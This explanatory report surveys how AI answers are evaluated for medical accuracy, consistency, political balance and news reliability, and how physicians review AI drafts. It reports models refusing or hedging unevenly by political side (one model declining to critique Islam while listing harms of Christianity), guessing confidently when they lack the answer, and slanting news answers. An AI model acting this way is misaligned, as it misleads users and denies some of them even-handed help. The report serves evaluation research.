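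The drawback is the cost of hiring enough graders. With two graders per case, the result can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer would need about 80 physicians per reply to measure a 70–30 split to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. That might be worthwhile for a few dozen important questions but not for thousands.

The spread of expert opinion also doesn't measure truth. If two physicians in ten wrongly thought a link between vaccines and autism was an open question, a judge trained to reproduce the spread would learn to give their view some weight. It would be better to grade answers to publicly disputed questions against the evidence. The spread is more informative where competent experts have good reasons to differ, as they may over how much risk a patient should accept.

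### A stricter scoring rule

A reply can collect a respectable score from minor criteria while missing what a patient most needs. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, designed a scoring rule to prevent this. Their test contains 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a reply gets no credit until it meets ten of them. From then on,

score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

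| Criteria met | Ordinary score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 15 | 50% | 29% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 did best of the 11 models, meeting 52.1% of the criteria on average but scoring 32.9% under the stricter rule. The formula alone would produce most of this gap, since a model that met 52.1% of the criteria in every case, and so never fell below ten, would score about 32%. Zheng and colleagues, however, take gaps like this as a sign that many replies earn scattered points without covering enough.

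The detailed results are better evidence of a problem. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as communicating clearly and including disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of a particular case. In 160 cases, no model met ten criteria. One of these concerned a patient on immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation. Every model left out the same specialist tests and steps for managing the drug's side effects.

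The threshold of ten comes from physicians' answers. Physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group graded the answers. They met 10.19 criteria on average, with a median of nine, so at least half would score zero. The physicians were not necessarily poor advisers, since doctors may leave out points that seem obvious to them, and 30 criteria may be more than a useful answer needs to cover. Zheng and colleagues do not present the threshold as a standard for safe use with patients.

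The rule also gives every criterion equal weight, so omitting a warning about a dangerous drug interaction is penalized no more than omitting a minor courtesy. HealthBench handles this better by giving criteria different point values, although someone still has to choose those values.

The choice of judge also matters. On a set of 82,500 verdicts, two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met, while the main judge, GPT-5.1, marked only 36.9%. Zheng and colleagues also trained a much smaller judge on physicians' verdicts. It matched the two groups more closely (average macro F1 of 0.826) than GPT-5.1 did (0.759) or than the groups matched each other (0.772). On the full test, the two judges agreed on four of the top five models, so the choice of judge changed the scores more than the rankings.

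### How the choice of questions sets the result

Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which three earlier models together scored above 50%. This keeps a test useful as models improve, and it also lowers every score. The remaining cases show where models are weak, but not how often a typical patient gets a good answer.

A company could truthfully advertise very different HealthBench scores for the same model, depending on whether it used the full test or one of its subsets. *MeditronFO* reports that gpt-oss-120b, graded by the same AI judge throughout, scored 90.1% on the subset that uses only the general criteria, 69.3% on the full test and 50.2% on the 1,000 conversations that OpenAI had selected as hard.

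In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots and found 49.6% of 250 answers problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. This widely repeated result depended heavily on what the researchers asked and how they defined a problem.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives two examples: whether 5G causes cancer, and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second assumes the benefits exist, so a good answer has to reject the premise. The graders counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay user towards ineffective treatment or harm, a broader category than false statements.

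Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, led to 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed questions, which often had one correct answer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. A test with only closed questions about vaccines would have made the same chatbots look much more reliable.

Tiller and colleagues acknowledged that their approach may have overstated how common problems are, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test* lists the version of ChatGPT they tested as 3.5, which was first released in 2022, so the result doesn't estimate how often current chatbots fail.

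A developer who wants such an estimate has to draw questions at random from what people really ask. Rare but dangerous questions would hardly appear in a random sample, so they need a separate test with its own score.

### Right once or right every time

Most tests grade one reply to each question. A parent who asks about the MMR vaccine twice, in slightly different words, may get a good answer and then a bad one, but such a test would record only one of them.

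Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and put them to 18 models several times. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and have to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all four variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of question groups solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

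These figures are a poor guide to how often medical advice changes between tries. The questions did not ask for advice, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved reading images, and the researchers had built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the method would work well for advice. A developer could ask each important question ten times in different wordings and report how often all ten replies were acceptable.

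Grading errors would add up in such a test. If graders wrongly failed 5% of good replies, a chatbot that always answered well would pass all ten tries only about 60% of the time. Kelly and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing questions with short, checkable answers. For advice, it would be safer for a second expert to check any reply that breaks an otherwise perfect run.

### Guessing and abstention

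A single grade can also hide how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model can only gain by guessing. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and abstention scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right then gains from answering only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If a model earns one point for a right answer and none for declining to answer, then with a one-point penalty for wrong answers it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A nine-point penalty raises that threshold to 90%. The penalty should therefore reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, which is much greater for a drug dose than for the date of a battle.

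Current models differ widely in how often they guess. On a test of factual knowledge, the "hallucination rate" is how often a model answers when it does not know the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4% for its predecessor Gemini 4 Argon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates for two newer models, 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

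A model can give more correct answers than another and also more wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten percentage points more than Argon. But it guessed wrong on 11% of the other 42%, or nearly 5% of all questions, compared with about 2% for Argon. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

An overall ranking can almost hide these differences. In the current version of its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives factual accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding guesses a weight of 5%. If the second part is 100 minus the hallucination rate, cutting a model's rate from 59% to 11% would add only 2.4 points to its overall score. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second overall despite guessing on most of the questions it could not answer. That weighting may suit a buyer who wants help with coding, but a hospital should look at the hallucination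 rate itself.

Disputed questions are harder to grade because declining to answer is sometimes a bad response, as it is when the question is whether vaccines cause autism. A chatbot that declines to say exactly how dangerous 7-OH is may be right, provided it explains what researchers do know. The rubric therefore has to specify, for each question, whether the evidence supports a conclusion. In Tiller and colleagues' audit, the chatbots refused only two of 250 questions, but that figure alone doesn't show how many they should have refused.

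### What people do with a good answer

Even a perfect grade applies only to the text of a reply. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how people use chatbot replies in a randomised study of 1,298 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Participants read medical scenarios and had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

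When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models did no better than the control group, identifying a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right care in fewer than 44.2%.

Part of the problem was that participants often left out important details in the conversation and did not always pick up the correct suggestion when a model made one. The omissions fit the finding that graders disagree when context is missing, since an incomplete question is harder to answer well and its answer is harder to judge. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people with real symptoms might have described them more carefully or been too frightened to do so.

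A developer can test for this by giving members of the public a scenario, letting them talk to the chatbot and grading the decision they make. For the MMR question, the developer would check whether parents could afterwards say which vaccines their child needed, when to get them and how risky it was to wait. Experts would still have to define the right decision, but they would no longer have to guess whether a parent would understand the chatbot's answer.

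## Testing and training for balance on political questions

People who grade AI answers about abortion, immigration or gun control often have a political stake in the verdict, which is rarely true of a physician grading an answer about a child's fever. The companies that employ these graders often have a stake too. Developers have therefore looked for tests of political balance that don't require a grader to decide which side is right.

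### Matching requests from opposite sides

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the best-known test of this kind. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics, mostly in American politics. Both requests in a pair ask for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or a summary of the research, but for opposing positions. A model passes if it helps both sides equally well, whatever the merits of their positions.

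In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers in a pair and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. The software records the probability the judge assigns to each verdict, and the pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets more than 50%. The judge also rates each answer from 1 to 5 for refusal and for hedging, which covers caveats, counterarguments and statements of doubt.

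Suppose two users ask for persuasive essays about voter ID laws, one in favour and one against. The model gives the supporter five paragraphs with court rulings and poll results. It gives the opponent three paragraphs and ends by pointing out that the laws are popular. The judge's probabilities might look like this:

| | Essay for ID laws | Essay against ID laws |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers this essay | 55% | 5% |
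| Judge gives it a hedging score of 4 or 5 | 10% | 80% |

That leaves 40% for "similarly helpful", so the pair fails. Hedging averages 45%, below the 50% cut-off, so the pair does not count as hedged, even though the opponent's essay is full of caveats. The hedging score therefore measures how much a model hedges overall, and only a direct comparison of the two essays can show that one side got most of the caveats.

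In Anthropic's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. Refusals were uncommon, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers. Anthropic treats this as a sign that a model considers counterarguments, but an answer gets the top hedging score when it is so qualified that its position is hard to make out, which someone who asked for a persuasive essay would not want.

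Anthropic designed the test, supplied the judge and entered its own models. It also ran Claude with its usual standing instructions, which ask for balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. As a check, GPT-5 judged a sample of the pairs and agreed with Claude on 92% of them, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. But most pairs pass, so the judges would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.55. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude failed it.

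### The same question in another language

Anthropic's results cannot show whether a model is as balanced in Arabic as in English. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. On each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software then learned to distinguish the passages for and against, and placed the neutral ones on a scale between them. This gives each model's "neutral point" relative to its own versions of the two sides, so nobody has to define the political centre.

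The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, the topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so developers cannot fix the problem with one correction per language.

Only 12% of the variation was systematic, though. The other 88% was between passages the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the ten requests were worded differently. A single answer is therefore a poor measure of a model's position. Translation may also explain part of the language effect, since the study used only one translation of each phrase. Swapping a word in the prompt for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

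Amayuelas and colleagues also applied Anthropic's procedure to 12,318 pairs of passages for and against. An AI judge found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. Every model did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed. When a pair was uneven, the judge preferred the supporting passage 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. Two other AI judges disagreed about how common unevenness was, but they found the same topics to be weakest and also preferred the supporting passages more often.

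### Training for consistency

A model can help both sides and still favour one through its choice of words and emphasis. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this covert political bias. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it listed ten harms, from covering up abuse to supporting authoritarian politics. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a shorter critique of particular laws and movements. Either answer might be defensible alone, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to suspect a double standard.

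The researchers, most of them from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built a test from 50 pairs of left- and right-coded subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. They used 20 kinds of request for each pair, which gave 1,000 paired requests. AI judges scored the answers on two metrics:

- **Sentiment consistency** compares the two answers and measures whether their tone and framing are equally favourable. The judge works from a list of 38 techniques, including loaded words, selective caveats and quoting experts from only one side.
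- **Helpfulness consistency** rates each answer separately for how directly and fully it does what the user asked.

Either metric alone is easy to game. A model can keep a consistent tone by hedging every answer, which helps nobody, or score well on helpfulness by enthusiastically agreeing with every user, which pushes each of them further towards the view they started with.

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, the reward was based on helpfulness. For the other half, a judge compared the model's answer with two prepared answers, one slanted left and one slanted right, and gave the highest reward to an answer midway between them. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so an unhelpful answer received no reward, however neutral its tone.

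| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |

The trained model beat every larger model in the study. It also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, whose requests are worded quite differently from its training prompts, so it had learned more than the format of those prompts. Instructions alone were less effective. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%.

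The researchers used Gemini as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in testing, so the model is less likely to have merely learned one judge's quirks. The prepared answers are a bigger concern, because they define what counts as balanced. If the left-slanted answers are mild and the right-slanted ones extreme, the midpoint will lean right. Phan and colleagues checked for this when choosing which model would write the answers, but did not test human-written answers. They also note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people hold.

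### Training on slanted examples

Developers do not always have balanced examples to train on, for example because the people who write them may mostly lean one way. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues tested whether labels can limit the resulting bias. They generated answers to political requests in four editorial styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and trained copies of a small Llama model on them. One copy saw the correct style label with each request, another saw labels in random order, and a third saw none. The researchers then tested the models with a label that had never appeared in training, "UNBIASED".

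| Version of the model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with random labels | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on slanted examples | 82.0% |

Correct labels helped, and the results with random labels show that the improvement did not come from the extra text in the prompt. The labelled model also hedged more evenly between the two sides. But training on slanted examples lowered performance by about 32 percentage points, and the labels recovered only 15 of them, so it is better to avoid slanted examples where possible than to rely on labels.

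The experiment was also easier than real life because Harris and colleagues had requested each answer in a particular style, so they knew the labels were right. A developer using human-written examples would need someone to judge how slanted each one was. Related Claude models wrote the training answers and graded the results, which may have made the method look better than it is. In a second experiment, on sycophancy in simple arithmetic, the method failed in three of nine training runs.

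### NewsBench

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, has experts define what a good answer about the news looks like, then trains AI judges to apply those experts' standards. Campbell Brown, a former television news anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, co-founded the company. She released its benchmark, NewsBench, in May 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections.

According to Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company wants panelists who can set aside their own politics, have public reputations to lose, judge hard questions better than current AI does, and come from different professions. It includes both parties but rejects a strict head count. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* reports a network of more than 500 experts, including Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican speaker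 of the House. A reputation gives an expert a reason to be careful, but well-known political figures also have past decisions and party ties to defend.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe a process that starts with candidates working through practice cases so that the company can check how carefully they reason. Senior experts then set standards for sources, factual accuracy and neutrality. Subject specialists apply the standards to real answers, and the company rewrites the standards where the specialists disagree. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) report in *NewsBench* that this raised agreement on classifying sources from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements. If the experts are deeply divided, a larger group considers the case and votes if necessary.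 The majority's verdict is then treated as the correct answer, and the AI judges get no information about the split.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* states that the company tuned its AI judges until they reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus. Goldfarb and colleagues, however, report an F1 score of 0.86 for neutrality, which is not the percentage of verdicts that match. The judge's F1 for source type was 0.81 or 0.75, depending on how much weight rare types receive. As with medical graders, a judge can match the experts' consensus more easily than it can match individual experts, whose agreement with one another on neutrality had an alpha of 0.72.

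Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% contained at least one factual error, and almost a quarter failed a neutrality check.

| Chatbot | Answers with an error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right |
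| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left |

Many errors were small and hard to notice. Gemini gave the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums as 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%. Claude attributed two quotations to a congressman who had died months earlier. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* found an error rate of 26% on long-running topics and 44% on breaking news. On questions about the elections, 90% of answers had an error, a partisan lean or a citation to foreign state-controlled media.

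About 15% of all answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited a state-controlled outlet. For example, ChatGPT cited the Chinese tabloid *Global Times* on the Uyghur genocide. More than 45% of all answers cited a commercial source. Claude and Grok both cited an online ammunition shop when asked about liberals' views on gun regulation. Claude had the best average score for source quality but the second-highest error rate. This fits the finding that good citations in Google's AI Overviews were a poor guide to the quality of the answers.

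### How much weight the figures can bear

Longer answers contain more claims, so they are more likely to include at least one error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims will contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 33% of the time. Differences in answer length could explain part of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude, because the published rates are not adjusted for length.

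The AI judge could also inflate the error rate by flagging true claims, much as a misinformation filter can remove more true documents than false ones. Wilde and colleagues tested the fact-checking judge on about 300 claims, after raising the share of unsupported ones to 20%. If a judge caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, about 82% of its flags would be correct in that sample, but only 27% would be correct if 2% of the claims were false. The experts' rules reduce this risk by requiring graders to mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it.

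The figures on state media depend on a disputed classification. Wilde and colleagues count Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, NPR or Deutsche Welle, which they consider editorially independent. A chatbot can also cite an outlet without repeating its propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), NPR and the company NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines.

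Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It charges AI companies a monthly fee for evaluations and sells data for training their models, so bad scores for the leading chatbots help advertise its services. Axios adds that some of the experts own shares in the company and that the venture fund of Perplexity, a rival chatbot maker, has invested in it. The results may still be right. These interests make outside checking more important, but the company keeps its test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Anthropic as asking to see the underlying data. Statement sought criticism by asking the four chatbots to assess the study, which does not replace an independent audit.

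For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% is not directly comparable with Forum AI's 30%, which includes small errors and comes from newer chatbots and different questions. But these human graders also found that inaccuracy was common, so Forum AI's result is unlikely to be due only to its use of AI judges. The broadcasters have a stake in the results too, because chatbots use their reporting and compete for their audiences.

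Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) also tested chatbots on the news. It reports that accuracy differed greatly between regions of the world and that imperfect prompts easily threw off the answers. None of these studies had a human journalist answer the same questions under the same conditions, so they can't show whether a newspaper would have done better.

### Equal treatment and unequal evidence

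NewsBench includes two prompts with opposite claims, one that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT failed both by agreeing with each claim, and Grok failed both by taking the right-wing position. Claude and Gemini passed by engaging with each claim without endorsing it. ChatGPT's answers might well have passed Anthropic's test, because they gave each user the same amount of help. On Phan and colleagues' metrics, they would probably have scored high for helpfulness and low for sentiment.

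The best argument for testing symmetry is that it doesn't require knowing who is right. A conservative and a liberal who disagree about politics can both see that one answer in a pair is longer, warmer or less hedged. Accuracy tests cannot detect this kind of slant, because two answers can contain the same facts and leave different impressions, as "The policy cut crime but raised costs" and "The policy raised costs but cut crime" do. On questions of value, such as how to weigh gun ownership against public safety, symmetry may be the only standard that both sides would accept.

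The best argument for accuracy is that people usually ask questions to find out what is true, and the evidence need not favour both parties equally. A chatbot that gives equally confident essays for and against a link between vaccines and autism would do well on a symmetry test, but it could lead a parent to leave a child unvaccinated.

An accurate chatbot can look partisan. Suppose a test contains 100 popular claims from each of two parties, and 10 of the first party's claims are false compared with 30 of the second's. A chatbot that identifies every falsehood will correct the second party three times as often. To correct both equally, it would have to let 20 of the second party's false claims pass or reject 20 of the first party's true ones. A test writer can also make either party look worse by choosing different claims.

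Phan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that training models to be truthful made them lean left. This may be because false claims are unevenly spread across the political spectrum, or because the people who wrote the training examples or the political tests had a slant of their own. The finding alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The two standards conflict in Phan and colleagues' own test. One of its requests is for evidence that a subject is good, and one of its pairs of subjects is veganism and the carnivore diet. Researchers have run randomised trials of vegan diets, but the evidence for eating only animal products comes mainly from case reports and surveys of people who already do it. An accurate model would therefore express more doubt about the carnivore diet. An AI judge could penalise that as "asymmetric skepticism", which is on the list of 38 techniques.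 A judge that knew the evidence might not, because the list also includes false balance, but a symmetry test is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The same problem makes the uneven results on climate change in *Clash of Languages* hard to interpret, because the extra hedging may be partly bias and partly a reflection of weaker arguments.

The standards conflict mainly on publicly disputed questions where one side's factual claims are weaker, and rarely on questions of value. On a mixed question such as voter ID, a good answer would report that proven cases of voter impersonation are rare, which weakens a common argument for ID laws. It would also report that studies have generally found the laws to have small effects on turnout, which weakens a common argument against them. It would then describe fairly how each side weighs election security against access to the vote.

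A test could apply the same division. For factual claims, graders would compare error rates rather than count corrections. For each party, they would calculate the share of false claims that the chatbot accepts and the share of true claims that it rejects. The accurate chatbot in the example would score zero on all four measures. A chatbot that accepted 20% of one party's false claims and 5% of the other's would be biased, however many claims it corrected in total. For value questions, graders would compare responses to matching requests, as Anthropic does. Someone would still have to decide which claims are false and which disputes are about values, so the test would need a panel that both sides trust.

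A third standard is whether users see a slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived left-leaning bias in how language models discussed contentious topics. Agreement across parties is good evidence of a problem with the tone. But users may see an accurate answer as slanted because they dislike its content, so a developer who trains on their reactions risks teaching the model sycophancy.

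### Federal purchasing rules

President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" in July 2025, and the White House budget office told agencies how to apply it in Memorandum M-26-04 that December. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* summarises the memo's two principles for AI that agencies buy. The AI must be truth-seeking, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also be ideologically neutral, a nonpartisan tool that does not encode ideological judgements. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

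The executive order requires agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Companies can partly satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure, such as by giving agencies a model's standing instructions or its evaluation results. That gives developers a reason to publish tests like Anthropic's. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's test appeared while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

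The government has a reasonable case for such rules. Any buyer may specify what it wants, and taxpayers of both parties pay for the software that helps officials draft letters and summarise evidence. The rules do not directly cover chatbots for the public, but may still affect them because companies would rather not train separate versions. *The Verge* made this point in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*.

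Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises Forum AI and co-wrote its technical papers, calls the memo a reasonable start. But Hall argues that government should not rule on individual AI answers, because that would lead to the state control of information that the First Amendment exists to prevent. Hall instead proposes independent evaluation by experts, a service that Forum AI sells.

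Officials also have a stake in how a model is judged. The executive order gives diversity, equity and inclusion policies as its example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality takes a position in a partisan dispute. The truth-seeking principle is hard to apply when an agency itself departs from the evidence. A chatbot that tells a parent vaccines do not cause autism follows the science but contradicts the CDC's revised page. A health official who applied the principle honestly would have to side with the chatbot against the department's own website.

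Officials can also use accusations of bias in unrelated disputes. In early 2026 the administration cut Anthropic out of federal contracts after a disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the decision partly by saying that military AI "will not be woke". A rule that only required disclosure would make this harder, because agencies could require every vendor to publish results on the same tests without deciding which political claims are true. Agencies would still have to choose the tests, and a vendor that scored well on symmetry might score badly on accuracy.

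## What expert reviewers catch and miss

Tests of accuracy and balance measure how a model tends to behave. The last safeguard is a person who reads its actual answers. A clinic can have a doctor approve each AI-drafted reply before it reaches a patient, but a company whose chatbot serves millions of people can only have experts read a sample, usually afterwards. The best evidence on how well reviewers do either job comes from medicine.

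### Advice that leaves something out

Most of the serious errors that reviewers of medical advice need to catch are omissions. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted these errors in *First, do NOHARM*, using the NOHARM benchmark, which they built from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For 100 cases, they listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. An answer is at fault if it recommends an action that should be avoided or leaves out one that the patient needs. The error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. The latest version of the benchmark adds ten variants of each case that differ only in details irrelevant to the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

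A doctor who followed the AI's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% if the doctor had done nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

These rates don't measure injury to real patients. The cases were hard enough that a doctor had consulted a specialist, and the AI grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might have provided anyway.

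Omissions are harder to catch than bad recommendations. In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with the next infusion after giving her preventive medication. A reviewer who knows the guidance can object to that suggestion. If an answer correctly recommended stopping the drug but left out a referral to an allergy specialist, the reviewer would have no incorrect sentence to object to and would have to notice that the referral was missing.

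*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, makes the same point about drafts of medical notes. To find what is missing from advice, a reviewer has to do most of the work of answering the question, which the AI was supposed to save. Omissions are easier to find in a summary, because a doctor can compare it with the full record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing information more often than invented information.

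Software can find some omissions that a reader of the finished answer would not. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test that planted faults in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71% of all the faults, and 97% when combined with a majority vote of AI judges. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had passed, the rule-based checker also found nine in which the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the test result that justified the decision.

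A human reviewer could use a similar method by writing down the essential points before reading the AI's answer, though none of these studies tested that.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI. But they often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and they scored below many AI systems working alone.

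If the physicians had added all of the assistant's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4, so the physicians were contributing something the model had missed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another 2026 randomised trial with a similar result, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses but doctors working with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

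The comparison may be a little unfair to the physicians. The scoring rewards completeness, and a busy doctor may not write down advice that seems obvious or that a colleague would normally give. Those who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, so they had not explored what it could offer. The study also asked them to write a plan rather than approve one written by an AI.

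### Approving what the AI wrote

PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and three-quarters of the group considered the drafts safe.

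Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Training does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them saw ChatGPT suggestions with errors planted in three of six cases. This group scored significantly lower than the physicians who saw the original suggestions, NEJM Clinician reports.

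Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Radiologists who use a real tool for months would have more time to learn its weaknesses, but also to get used to it being right.

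A citation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* first answered questions about skin conditions on their own, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder. Still, a reviewer who checks only whether the source appears to match the answer could miss many important errors.

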